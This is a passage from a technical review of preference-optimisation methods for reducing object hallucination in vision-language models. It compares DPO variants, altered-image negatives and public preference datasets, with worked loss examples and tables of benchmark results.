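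Every earlier method leaves much of the problem unsolved. Even after training with SENTINEL, the best of them on the 7B model, nearly four answers in ten assert that the missing object is present. These rates do not carry over to ordinary photographs, because Yang and colleagues picked images on which untrained models fail. This selection probably also makes the trained models look slightly better than they are, since any change to a model might fix some of the errors the images were chosen for, and the benchmark does not count new errors on other images.

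HII-DPO, in the last row, is Yang and colleagues' own method. It trains on the same kind of masked images, made from 8,000 photographs in another collection, Visual Genome, and filtered to keep those on which the model to be trained hallucinates. The model writes both responses in each pair, which are identical up to a certain sentence. The rejected sentence then mentions something the detector cannot find, while the preferred one mentions only things it can. On Object HalBench, HII-DPO cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about images, fell only from 78.5% to 77.8%.

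Because the training and test images come from the same masking procedure, some of the gain on the new benchmark could come from the model adapting to masks. One of the printed descriptions from the trained model calls the area around a tree trunk "black", apparently describing the mask. Yang and colleagues checked for this effect by training on images with objects masked at random, without selecting those that led the model to make errors. This brought the 7B model down to 40.3% when asked directly and 37.2% in descriptions, about the same as SENTINEL, which does not use these masked images. The remaining improvement, to 28.1% and 18.8%, must then come largely from selecting images on which the model's expectations lead to errors.

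Whether the model now pays more attention to the image is a harder matter. Yang and colleagues split the log-odds of claiming that an object is present into two parts, where m is the image and q the accompanying text:

log [ p(present | m, q) / p(absent | m, q) ] = log [ p(m | present, q) / p(m | absent, q) ] + log [ p(present | q) / p(absent | q) ]

The first term on the right is the evidence from the image. The second is the expectation from the text alone, such as a sink after the word "kitchen". They point out that training can reduce hallucination by strengthening the first term or weakening the second.

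Suppose the text makes a sink nine times as likely as no sink, and the image favours its absence by three to one. The odds of claiming a sink are then 9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1, and the claim would be a hallucination. If training lowers the expectation from the text to even odds, the result is 1 to 3, and the model correctly leaves the sink out. In another kitchen, where a half-hidden sink gives evidence of two to one in its favour, the same change lowers the odds from 18 to 1 to 2 to 1. The model will now omit a real sink much more often, although the evidence it gets from each image has not changed.

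A model could lower its loss on HII-DPO's training pairs without using the image. The masked object is missing from every image, so a general reluctance to name the most typical object in a scene would be enough. The results for the 13B model are consistent with such a habit. Its false mentions in descriptions fell from 67.9% to 17.5%, but when asked directly it still said "yes" 43.8% of the time, hardly less than after ordinary DPO. A model that had learned to notice that the object was missing should do well at both tasks. However, the training prompts asked only for descriptions, so what the model learned may not have carried over to questions. Coverage would help to decide between these explanations, but Yang and colleagues do not report it in their AMBER results.

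Newer models show an even wider gap between the two tasks. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that the masked object was present only 3.6% of the time, but it mentioned the object in 47.0% of its descriptions. HII-DPO reduced these figures to 2.2% and 17.4%. The model could already detect that the object was missing, so training had little to improve there and mainly reduced how often the descriptions included the expected object anyway.

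### Questions that contradict the image

The same separation appears with HalluVL-DPO, the training method Khayatan and colleagues used to teach LLaVA-1.5-7B to reject false premises. When they applied it to Qwen2-VL-7B, a stronger model, its rejection of false premises on HalluScope rose from 58.0% to 80.4%. Its accuracy on direct questions changed little, going from 93.3% to 93.4% for objects that are present, from 96.6% to 96.1% for unrelated absent ones and from 85.3% to 83.3% for plausible absent ones. The model's perception had not improved, as far as these questions measure it, but the model relied on it more when the prompt contradicted the image.

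CP-Bench has matching questions with true and false assumptions, so it is a better test for a general habit of denial. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. In the weighted version, a separate language model rated how clearly the answers in each training pair contrasted, from one to three, and the pair's loss was multiplied by that rating.

| Model | False assumption | True assumption |
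|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.5 | 100 |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 |
| with the weighted version | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.2 | 88.0 |
| with HalluVL-DPO | 63.4 | 75.3 |
| with the weighted version | 75.0 | 69.6 |

Both models became better at questions with false assumptions and worse at questions with true ones, and weighting increased both effects. Still, a model that denied objects regardless of the image would reject true and false assumptions equally often. If every error on a true assumption is a denial, the trained Qwen2-VL rejected 63.4% of the false assumptions and 24.7% of the true ones, a gap of 39 points, compared with seven before training. The image clearly affects the answer more than it did. But as the example of the three baseball photographs shows, a uniform push towards denial can also reveal differences that the reference model had already detected but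 that its tendency to agree with the prompt had hidden.

A purely textual habit helps the model less here than in HII-DPO because of the mix of training pairs. Khayatan and colleagues included equal numbers of questions with true and false assumptions, about 3,300 of each in the 20,000 pairs, so denial is not always the preferred answer. In about 3,300 other pairs, the question is about a real object and the answers differ on an attribute, such as its colour. Both answers accept that the object exists, so the model can't rank them by preferring denials.

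To find out what each type of pair contributed, Khayatan and colleagues removed one type at a time and kept the total number of pairs constant. Most removals mainly hurt the benchmarks whose questions resembled the missing type, but removing the attribute pairs lowered performance on all of them. This broad loss suggests that having to check the colour had taught the model something more useful than how to recognise rejected answers by their style. The model could have recognised some that way, because a separate language model had written only the rejected answers in those pairs, and the edits in POVID may have left a similar cue. But such a cue would be unlikely to help on every benchmark.

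## Altered images as negative examples

When two answers differ only in the colour of a kettle, the model has to use the image to choose between them, provided nothing else in the wording reveals which is better. Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, avoids that condition by adding a comparison in which the answer stays the same and the image changes, so the text can't reveal which pairing is preferred. With mDPO, Bunny, the small model that had learned about as much without images as with them, hallucinated far less, although its descriptions also covered less of each picture. Later researchers have questioned whether the formula is sound, and they disagree about what the changed image should look like.

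### One answer with two images

Wang and colleagues call the added term conditional preference optimisation, or CoPO. It takes the preferred answer y_w and asks how much more likely training has made it with the matching image m than with an altered image m′:

L_image = −log σ( β log[ p(y_w | m, q) / p_ref(y_w | m, q) ] − β log[ p(y_w | m′, q) / p_ref(y_w | m′, q) ] )

This is the DPO loss, except that the rejected example is the preferred answer paired with the altered image. For the earlier kitchen photograph, the preferred answer is "A green kettle and two cups", and m′ is a crop that leaves out the kettle. The table gives invented log-probabilities for that answer and the resulting implicit rewards when β is 0.1.

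| | Matching image | Altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −12 | −20 |
| Model after some training | −11 | −23 |
| Implicit reward | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.4, and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.513. The answer's log-probability under the reference model was already 8 nats lower without the kettle, but that gap doesn't reduce the loss, because the implicit reward measures only the change since training began. A model therefore starts with the same loss whether it uses its images well or ignores them.

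Now suppose that training had made the answer five times as likely regardless of the picture. Both implicit rewards would be 0.16, so the margin would be zero and the loss would still be 0.693. Learning a preference from the text alone therefore doesn't reduce this loss.

Three-quarters of the margin in the table comes from making the answer less likely with the altered image, and a model could take another shortcut here by learning to recognise altered images. If every m′ were a black rectangle, the model could learn to lower the answer's probability whenever it saw one and describe ordinary photographs exactly as before. The loss can also fall while the answer becomes less likely with both images, as long as the drop is larger with the altered one. Wang and colleagues keep the ordinary DPO loss alongside the image contrast and add an anchor, a term that penalises drops in the preferred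 answer's probability.

Altered images can also be used to produce negative answers without entering the comparison themselves. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, the model writes a faulty answer from a distorted picture, and that answer becomes the negative for the original picture.

### Results against ordinary DPO

Before training, 43.0% of Bunny's responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object. The rate was 44.3% after ordinary DPO and 27.0% after mDPO. Coverage on AMBER fell from 75.6% to 74.1% with ordinary DPO and to 67.4% with mDPO, so the model trained on image contrasts also left out more real objects.

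Bunny's fall in coverage means that it mentioned about 11% fewer of the labelled objects, which could explain some of the improvement. If it had dropped true and false objects in the same proportion, and errors were independent, the share of responses containing a hallucination would have fallen from 43.0% to about 39%. This estimate is rough because the coverage and hallucination figures come from different benchmarks, but it suggests that brevity doesn't explain most of the drop to 27.0%.

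LLaVA-1.5-7B shows no such trade-off. Its coverage was 51.8% before training and 52.4% after mDPO, while the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination fell from 34.7% to 24.5%. On MMHal-Bench, its hallucination rate was 54% after mDPO, only about three answers out of 96 better than with no preference training. Ordinary DPO had raised the rate to 65%. When Wang and colleagues trained Bunny without parts of the method, removing the image contrast hurt performance more than removing the anchor.

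mDPO has not outperformed ordinary DPO in every study. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the human corrections in RLHF-V. Ordinary DPO lowered the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 51.0% to 37.5%, while mDPO lowered it only to 49.8%. (The 49.8% may be a mistake, since no whole number of answers out of 96 gives that percentage.) On HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and for errors driven by language, ordinary DPO raised overall accuracy from 47.7% to 55.6%, while accuracy with mDPO was 47.3%.

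The settings may explain part of this. Li and colleagues ran mDPO with its original β of 0.1, which did worse in their own method than values around 0.5. Even so, an image contrast evidently doesn't guarantee a better model than ordinary DPO when someone other than the method's developers chooses the data.

### The normalising term that no longer cancels

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, object to the formula itself. The normalising term Z cancels only between answers to the same image and prompt. With two images, the difference between the rewards is

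r(m, q, y_w) − r(m′, q, y_w) = u + c

where u is the margin that mDPO uses and

c = β log Z(m, q) − β log Z(m′, q)

The image contrast in mDPO leaves c out. Liu and colleagues call this non-rigorous and say that it limits the resulting models.

Including c would change the weight of a pair but not the direction in which the pair pushes the model, because in the derivation c does not depend on the parameters being trained. The weight should be σ(−(u + c)), but mDPO uses σ(−u). Z(m, q) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's answers to question q about image m, so it is larger where the reference model already tends to give good answers. For an intact photograph and a damaged copy, c will usually be positive, so mDPO will give the pair somewhat more weight than the formula calls for.

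A toy example shows roughly how large c might be. Suppose each image has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 0.2 and a bad one with reward 0, and β is 0.1. The reference model picks the good answer 80% of the time with the intact photograph and 30% of the time with the altered one. Then Z is 6.11 for the intact image and 2.92 for the altered one, and c is 0.074. At the start of training, the pair's weight should be 0.48, but mDPO gives it 0.50. Larger differences between rewards would increase this discrepancy, but they must be large before c matters much.

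The gap that Liu and colleagues found in mDPO's formula is real, but it looks more like an unstated assumption than a mistake in the calculation. Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to one image doesn't change anyone's preference between those answers, so comparing answers can't determine the constant. We can therefore choose it separately for each image so that Z equals 1, which makes c zero and the formula exact. This choice assumes that preferences between images follow this particular version of the reward. No one has collected such preferences, because the matching image counts as the better one by construction.

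### A second answer for the second image

Their fix, symmetric multimodal preference optimisation (SymMPO), goes back to comparing answers. For each training image, it uses CLIP to find the most similar other image in the dataset, and obtains a good answer to the same prompt for that image as well. Each answer then serves as the negative for the other image. In one printed example, the prompt is "How do these people know each other?" and each image shows a group at a table. One answer mentions two men and a woman, and the other also mentions a child.

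If y and y′ are the good answers for images m and m′, the main term of SymMPO is the sum of two DPO losses. One prefers y to y′ given m, and the other prefers y′ to y given m′. Each loss compares two answers for the same image, so Z cancels as in standard DPO.

The arrangement also blocks preferences learned from text. Suppose the model has a margin of d in favour of y whatever the picture. For the other image, its margin is then −d, and the combined loss is

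−log σ(d) − log σ(−d)

This is smallest when d is zero, where it equals 1.386, the value at the start of training. To get below that, the model has to prefer different answers for different images. Unlike mDPO's contrast, this one pairs natural photographs with each other, so the model can't succeed by detecting image damage.

SymMPO keeps ordinary DPO, adds a small penalty when the two margins differ in size, and applies an anchor to both good answers. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 images and prompts. In the table, the AMBER column gives accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions, and the other columns give the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

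| Model and training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 56.5 | 56.2 | 71.8 |
| 7B, ordinary DPO | 12.9 | 49.0 | 71.3 |
| 7B, mDPO | 19.9 | 50.0 | 80.6 |
| 7B, SymMPO | 19.5 | 42.7 | 82.6 |
| 13B, none | 51.2 | 59.4 | 71.3 |
| 13B, ordinary DPO | 15.4 | 45.8 | 69.2 |
| 13B, mDPO | 20.9 | 43.8 | 83.8 |
| 13B, SymMPO | 20.4 | 39.6 | 84.9 |

Both methods that use a second image score 9 to 16 points higher than ordinary DPO on AMBER's questions, but they do worse on Object HalBench's long descriptions. Liu and colleagues suspect the training data, because the captions they used to sort true claims from false ones mostly describe objects and the overall scene. But ordinary DPO was trained on answers sorted in the same way, so this doesn't explain why adding image terms made the descriptions less reliable. Ordinary DPO may have produced shorter descriptions,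 but the results don't include coverage, which would have shown this.

SymMPO beats mDPO in every row, narrowly on Object HalBench and AMBER and by four to seven answers on MMHal-Bench. These results don't show whether the repaired mathematics caused the improvement, because SymMPO also gives the model a second good answer for every example and penalises unequal margins, and no run changes only the treatment of Z. Removing the symmetric loss from the 7B version raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 42.7% to 50.0%, lowered AMBER accuracy by 0.9 points and slightly improved the response-level result on Object HalBench, to 18.1%. Removing the penalty on unequal margins raised the MMHal-Bench rate to 54.2%, and removing the anchor raised it to 59.4%. A direct test would keep mDPO's single answer, estimate c for each pair and correct the weights. The toy calculation suggests that this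 correction would change little.

### What the altered image should lose

A good negative for the image contrast has to make the answer false while giving the model as few other clues as possible. A black image certainly leaves the answer about the kettle unsupported, but the model can distinguish it from the original without looking for a kettle. Once the model has learned to do this and reached a margin of 3, the pair's weight is 0.05, a tenth of its starting value, so the pair has little further effect on training.

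Rotating the photograph by 30 degrees has the opposite fault. The kettle is still green and there are still two cups, yet the loss trains the model to make this true answer less likely. As long as the model treats the two versions alike, the margin stays near zero and the pair keeps its full weight of 0.5. The gradients from the two nearly identical inputs mostly cancel, leaving the part due to the tilt of the picture. So the model learns either to give a correct answer less probability or to respond to the tilt, which is irrelevant.

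Longer answers can contain both statements that the altered image makes false and statements that remain true. If an answer describes ten objects and the crop removes only the kettle, the other nine statements may still be true, but the loss lowers the probability of the whole description. That could be one reason Bunny's coverage fell, though nobody has tested it.

In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to remove only the important content from each photograph. They make 30 copies of the photograph, mask a random 9% of each copy, and keep the copy whose CLIP vector is least similar to the original's. Since every mask covers the same area, they take the largest change in the vector as a sign that the mask has hit the most important content. This step doesn't use the prompt or the answer, so it finds what is important to the picture in general. That will often be the thing an answer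 describes, but if the question is about a small object in the corner, the mask could miss it and the altered image would still fully support the answer.

They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with this negative and with four alternatives. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

| Altered image | MMHal-Bench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Most important 9% masked | 36 | 10.3 |
| Random crop | 42 | 11.3 |
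| All black | 41 | 12.3 |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 46 | 12.5 |
| Random 30% masked in blocks | 42 | 14.1 |

The first and last rows show that masking a well-chosen 9% of the picture works better than masking 30% at random, so where the picture is masked seems to matter more than how much of it is masked. Rotation, which usually leaves the answer true, has the worst result on MMHal-Bench, but the differences there are small. Only five answers separate the best negative from a plain black image.

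The rest of the training recipe complicates any comparison with mDPO. PEA-DPO in this form uses no reference model. It compares average log-probabilities per token and stops training on a pair once the margin reaches a target. For images the target is 4.5 nats, which means the answer must be, on average, about 90 times as likely per token with the intact photograph as with the masked one. Many tokens are predictable from the words before them, so few pairs are likely to reach this target, and training rarely stops penalising partly true answers.

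Feng and colleagues also tested the method with each part removed in turn. Removing the image term raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 36% to 38%, while removing the answer pairs raised it to 45%, so most of the improvement comes from the answer pairs. In their main results on Object HalBench, 4.3% of PEA-DPO's responses contained a hallucinated object, compared with 35.7% of mDPO's, but the mDPO figures are taken from Wang and colleagues, who trained on fewer and different pairs. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7% for the 7B model and from 51.0% to 50.0% for the 13B model, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a slightly conservative strategy.

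Noise does better in other comparisons. *IRIS* (2026) compares four kinds of altered image over two rounds of preference training on LLaVA-1.5-7B. After the first round, all four gave similar results, with hallucinations in 17.5% to 20.4% of AMBER responses. After the second, the rate fell to 11.3% with noise and 15.7% with cropping, but stayed at 19.3% with black images and rose slightly to 21.6% with a randomly chosen different photograph. This would be expected if the model had already learned all it could from the easy negatives. The comparison does not report coverage, so some of the advantage of noise may again come from the model saying less.

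*CHiP* (2025) also finds that noise and cropping work better than black images and unrelated photographs. Its explanation is that an altered image should keep much of the original's visual information. *MCM-DPO* (2025) draws the same conclusion for alt text, the short descriptions written for people who can't see an image, on weaker evidence. Noise scores highest on all four measures of overlap with a reference text, but black images beat crops on three of them, and none of the four tests whether the description is true. Adding more noise improved the results up to step 700 of the noising procedure, then made them worse.

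Two papers that both report "500 steps" may have used very different negatives, because the damage to a picture depends on the noise schedule as well as the step count. The procedure mixes random values into the photograph a little at a time, and the schedule sets how much is added at each step. With the linear schedule of the original diffusion models, a picture at step 500 keeps only 28% of its contrast, under noise of almost full strength, and at step 700 it keeps only 8%. Gentler schedules leave much more, and *CHiP*, which stops at step 500, describes its noised images as still holding a significant amount of visual information.

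It is similarly unclear what mDPO's own negative looks like. Wang and colleagues made it by randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image, and reported that this worked best of the alterations they tried. This could mean that the crop kept less than 20% of the image or that it removed less than 20%. A fragment that small would seldom support the whole answer, whereas an image with only a narrow strip removed nearly always would. Later papers don't settle this. Feng and colleagues describe mDPO's negative as completely uninformative, Liu and colleagues as a geometric transformation, and Li and colleagues, in their comparison of negatives, as generated by diffusion. A baseline labelled "mDPO" in such a comparison may therefore use a different negative from the original.

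The findings fit together better if a good negative is an altered image that looks as much like the original as possible but still contradicts the answer. Similarity alone can't explain them, because a rotated photograph is very similar to the original and makes a poor negative. The amount removed can't explain them either, given the result for random blocks. Few of these experiments check that each altered image contradicts its answer, which would require a person or another model to compare every answer with the altered image.

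### Several negatives for each example

A single altered image can only show the model one way of being wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of an apple. A negative showing a green apple may teach the model about colour and leave it unable to tell an apple from a pear. Their method, MISP-DPO, compares the matching image with three others at once. For each altered image, let a be the answer's implicit reward with that image minus its implicit reward with the matching one. The loss is

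L = log( 1 + exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + exp(a₃) )

With one altered image, this loss is the same as the one in mDPO. With three, it starts at log 4, or 1.386, and each negative has a weight of 0.25. If the model learns to separate two of them from the matching image by a margin of 3 and the last not at all, their weights become 0.02, 0.02 and 0.48. Training concentrates on the negatives the model has not yet separated from the matching image, so an easy negative does little harm when there is also a harder one. But a negative that still fits the answer would also get a large weight, so the choice of negatives is important. The formula also leaves out the normalising terms, now for four images.

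The negatives are other photographs from COCO. Li and colleagues use CLIP to represent how each candidate differs from the matching image, given the prompt. They then break these differences into components with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features. They favour candidates whose differences are large or hard for the autoencoder to reconstruct, and unlike those of the negatives already chosen. For a fruit cake, they selected cakes with other decorations, sandwiches, and a scene that included a cake, but not as the main subject.

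The table shows the share of MMHal-Bench answers that GPT-4.1-mini judged to contain a hallucination, for different sets of negatives. All the models except those in the first row learned from the same RLHF-V answer pairs.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 18.1 | 22.3 |
| Ordinary DPO, no altered image | 37.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Three random photographs | 36.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
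| One cropped, one noised, one selected | 35.4 | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| One noised, two selected | 33.3 | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Three selected (MISP-DPO) | 32.3 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

Using three random photographs as negatives improves on ordinary DPO by one answer for LLaVA and makes Qwen2.5-VL-7B worse. Selected photographs do better in all three columns, so the choice of negatives matters more than their number. Li and colleagues found no further benefit from using more than three, and HallusionBench results declined with five. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the most capable of these models, the full method only matches ordinary DPO on this benchmark, but it adds 1.3 points of accuracy on HallusionBench.

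Li and colleagues also tried the three photographs most similar to the original as negatives. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, this gave a hallucination rate of 19.8%, worse than ordinary DPO. For SymMPO, however, similar photographs were among the best negatives, along with noised and synthetic images, and all three did better than black images and crops. The results probably differ because an image contrast treats the original answer as wrong for the similar photograph, even when it is correct. If the answer describes a green kettle and two cups in a kitchen, for example, a photograph of another kitchen may contain them too. SymMPO obtains a new answer for the second photograph and compares the two answers, so the statements they share largely cancel out and the model learns mainly from the differences.

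## Three public preference datasets tried on one model

Similar photographs work well in SymMPO because the statements that two answers share mostly cancel out, and the model learns from the rest. The same is true of two answers to a single image, so a dataset's usefulness depends on how its makers produced the differences between answers. For RLHF-V, people corrected a model's errors. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked the answers of twelve models, and for POVID it wrote errors into answers presumed to be good. Amirloo and colleagues used DPO to train the same model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, on each dataset. Training on RLHF-V and VLFeedback moved its score on open-ended questions by about ten points in opposite directions.

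### How the pairs were made

For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) collected answers to about 1,400 prompts from the vision-language model Muffin and asked annotators to rewrite only the false passages. The corrected text became the preferred answer and Muffin's original became the rejected one. The corrected answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected passages. The errors were mostly about objects (41%), positions (20%) and numbers (17%).

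They chose corrections over rankings because, in their account, two answers can differ in more than the behaviour people actually prefer. They can also differ in shallow features that happen to go with that behaviour, such as certain words, and in random variation in phrasing. A model that learns the shallow features can raise its reward without improving, and the random variation means it needs more data. Correcting a passage in place leaves little difference besides the preferred behaviour. It also produces an answer without the error, whereas the best of several ranked answers may still contain one.

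Yu and colleagues also changed the loss so that corrected passages count for more. Ordinary DPO weights the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Their version multiplies those of the corrected tokens by a factor γ greater than 1 and divides the total by the sum of the weights. If 10 of 64 tokens are corrections and γ is 5, the corrections carry 48% of the weight instead of 16%. After the full procedure, the share of Muffin's responses on Object HalBench that contained a hallucinated object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. Not all of this drop can be attributed to the preference pairs, because the procedure also added training on human-written answers from VQAv2 and stopped cropping the training images.

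VLFeedback is much larger. According to *Silkie* (2023), it has 80,000 instructions, with answers from a pool of twelve models and grades from GPT-4V. GPT-4V also wrote about 37% of the answers, so it graded many of its own. Two answers to the same prompt often come from different models, so they can differ in length, tone and level of detail as well as in accuracy.

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, which uses 17,000 answers from LLaVA's training data as the preferred answers. GPT-4V was asked to write rejected versions by adding objects that typically go with the scene, changing how objects relate, or altering attributes. One photograph shows two men in a small boat, one standing and watching a television while the other rows. In GPT-4V's version, the men have fishing poles, the man who was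 standing is sitting, and both are watching the television. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V introduced mistakes into the reasoning and changed the conclusion where necessary.

POVID's preferred answers are less reliable than this suggests. GPT-4 wrote them without seeing the images, and Yu and colleagues warn that data of this kind inevitably contains hallucinations. The damage may be limited, though, because an error that GPT-4V left unchanged appears in both answers, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises it much.

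### One model, three different results

Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on each full dataset and then on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs from each. They used ordinary DPO throughout, so the RLHF-V runs lacked the extra weight on corrections. They also used a later release of RLHF-V, with 5,700 pairs and answers from more sources.

In the table, "open questions" means LLaVA-Bench-in-the-Wild, which has 60 tasks graded by GPT-4. MM-Vet tests knowledge and visual reasoning. MMHal-Bench-V is the version of MMHal-Bench in which the judge is given the image.

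| Training pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | Open questions | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| RLHF-V, 5,700 | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 | 64.26 |
| RLHF-V, 5,000 | 84.39 | 3.35 | 72.09 | 39.72 | 64.68 |
| VLFeedback, 80,000 | 81.84 | 2.99 | 90.55 | 43.85 | 66.67 |
| VLFeedback, 5,000 | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| POVID, 17,000 | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.05 | 40.60 | 73.48 |
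| POVID, 5,000 | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |

RLHF-V gives the best MMHal-Bench-V score and the worst results for open questions, MM-Vet and coverage. The model probably learned to say less, since it mentions fewer of the objects in the image, but confirming this would require response lengths. POVID has nearly the opposite effect on descriptions. Coverage rises by more than five points with the full dataset, and POPE also improves, but MM-Vet gets worse.

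With VLFeedback, sixteen times as many pairs made no difference to MMHal-Bench-V. The additional data improved the score on open questions by 7.5 points but lowered POPE by 4.5. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar fall in POPE, from 85.9 to 83.7, when they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLFeedback. Many of the preferred answers come from GPT-4V, so the model may have learned to answer more like GPT-4V without learning to check objects more carefully. Amirloo and colleagues describe the benefit as similar to distillation, in which one model learns from another's output.

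Small gaps in this table mean little. The two RLHF-V runs share most of their pairs, yet they differ by 0.09 on MMHal-Bench-V and by 2.6 points on MM-Vet. Amirloo and colleagues also searched over learning rates, values of β and numbers of passes through the data, and reported the best result for each method, which tends to inflate all the scores.

Matching the dataset sizes changes one conclusion, because POVID's tiny lead over RLHF-V on the original MMHal-Bench depended on having three times as much data. With that benchmark's text-only judge, the full POVID dataset scored 3.16 and RLHF-V 3.15, in line with Zhou and colleagues' claim that POVID does best. With 5,000 pairs each, POVID scored 2.93 and RLHF-V 3.25.

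Zhou and colleagues had also found that all the preference datasets improved LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet, while every run here fell below LLaVA-1.6's score before preference training. Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the pairs lack the specialised knowledge a stronger model would need to improve. They add that larger datasets moved the model further from its starting score. This is true of RLHF-V and POVID, but the full VLFeedback dataset left the model closer to its starting score than the sample did.

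### Changing one part at a time

The datasets differ in their images, prompts and both answers, so the first comparison can't show which of these matters. VLFeedback is large and varied enough to test them separately. Amirloo and colleagues first kept its preferred answers and replaced each rejected answer with a copy of the preferred one to which GPT-4 had added plausible errors. One example in their instructions to GPT-4 changes a quilting book's title and authors. They then restricted the prompts to those LLaVA had seen in supervised fine-tuning, and finally restricted the preferred answers to a single source. Every run used 5,000 pairs.

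| Prompts | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | Open questions | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Several models | Lower-ranked | 86.31 | 3.00 | 83.10 | 43.21 | 68.03 |
| Varied | Several models | Errors added | 85.59 | 3.33 | 86.65 | 37.98 | 68.66 |
| Already seen | Several models | Errors added | 87.63 | 2.96 | 86.55 | 41.47 | 70.44 |
| Already seen | GPT-4V | Errors added | 86.78 | 3.02 | 86.77 | 40.14 | 69.08 |
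| Already seen | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Errors added | 87.52 | 3.01 | 88.64 | 42.16 | 70.13 |

Training on the original pairs raised the MMHal-Bench-V score by 0.25, and replacing the rejected answers with ones that had a single altered detail raised it by a further 0.33. Results on open questions improved too, but the MM-Vet score dropped by more than five points. Rejected answers with one altered detail evidently improve faithfulness more than lower-ranked answers from another model do, though they seem to reduce general ability somewhat.

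With familiar prompts, most of the gain on MMHal-Bench-V disappeared, but POPE and coverage improved. Amirloo and colleagues suggest that the MMHal-Bench-V score may be lower because longer responses have more opportunities for error. They conclude that new prompts bring no substantial benefit. That seems right for open questions, where the score barely changed, but less so for MMHal-Bench-V.

The last two rows are the most surprising, because LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers worked as well as GPT-4V's even though LLaVA is generally weaker than the model being trained. The text-only judge scored GPT-4V's answers 3.30 and LLaVA's 3.03, but when the judge could see the images, the difference was 0.01.

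Amirloo and colleagues, however, used only the weaker model's answers that GPT-4V had ranked best for each prompt. They note that this still relies indirectly on the ranking, though in practice a signal that is easier to collect, such as users' thumbs up or down, might identify good answers.

### Errors the model makes when it can't see

GPT-4 and GPT-4V can write plausible errors, but the model being trained may not make the same ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a stage to POVID in which that model produced negatives from noisy images. When the text already mentions a knife, for instance, moderate noise can make "fork" more likely than the correct "plate", but too much noise makes "pixel" the most likely word.

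To create these negatives, the model predicts the most likely next word at each position from the preceding words of the preferred answer, not from its own earlier predictions. Amirloo and colleagues found that this often produces nonsense, such as "The imageliner in the image is not. white." The model already gives a sentence like that a very low probability, so it learns little from rejecting it in DPO. When Amirloo and colleagues added this kind of negative to 5,000 POVID pairs, the MMHal-Bench-V score fell from 2.93 to 2.64, whereas Zhou and colleagues had reported a benefit on LLaVA-1.5.

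Amirloo and colleagues designed bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS) to avoid these problems. It needs only images with good answers, which LLaVA's existing training data supplies, and doesn't require annotators or a stronger model.

The method blocks the language model's attention to most of the visual tokens and leaves the pixels unchanged. Each token has an independent 99% chance of being hidden, so the model can use about ten out of 1,000. It fills the gaps with what usually appears in similar scenes, but the remaining tokens keep its guesses fairly realistic.

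The model then rewrites the good answer one sentence at a time. BDHS cuts each sentence at a random point, and the model completes it with most of the image hidden. For example, "The jetliner in the image is blue and red" becomes "The jetliner in the image is white." For each new sentence, the model starts from the original answer, so a mistake in one sentence doesn't affect the rest. If a sentence begins with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps the word half the time, because the original word often determines the rest of the sentence.

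Some completions only reword the original answer, so BDHS uses a separate model to convert both answers into vectors and tries again if their cosine similarity is 0.97 or higher. On the fifth and last attempt, the model writes the whole answer without using any of the original. About 74% of the answers are different enough after one attempt and over 90% after four. When noise replaces masking, more than 99% pass the filter, but many of them pass because they just describe the image as blurry.

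The filter also checks only that the answers differ, so a negative can still be true. For a picture of Big Ben, a version that hid 98% of the tokens produced a negative describing "a clock tower with a blue sky", which is less specific than the original but may well be correct. Training on such a pair would teach the model to be specific, not necessarily to be faithful.

All the trained models in the next table were trained on the same 5,000 images, prompts and preferred answers from POVID, so only the rejected answers differ. In the "during training" version, the model generates new rejected answers as it trains.

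| Rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench-V | Open questions | MM-Vet | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 86.40 | 2.75 | 80.85 | 43.94 | 68.13 |
| GPT-4V's errors | 88.18 | 2.93 | 81.89 | 43.39 | 71.80 |
| BDHS, noisy image | 88.60 | 2.48 | 84.53 | 41.38 | 75.16 |
| BDHS, masking | 88.75 | 2.71 | 86.33 | 43.40 | 75.58 |
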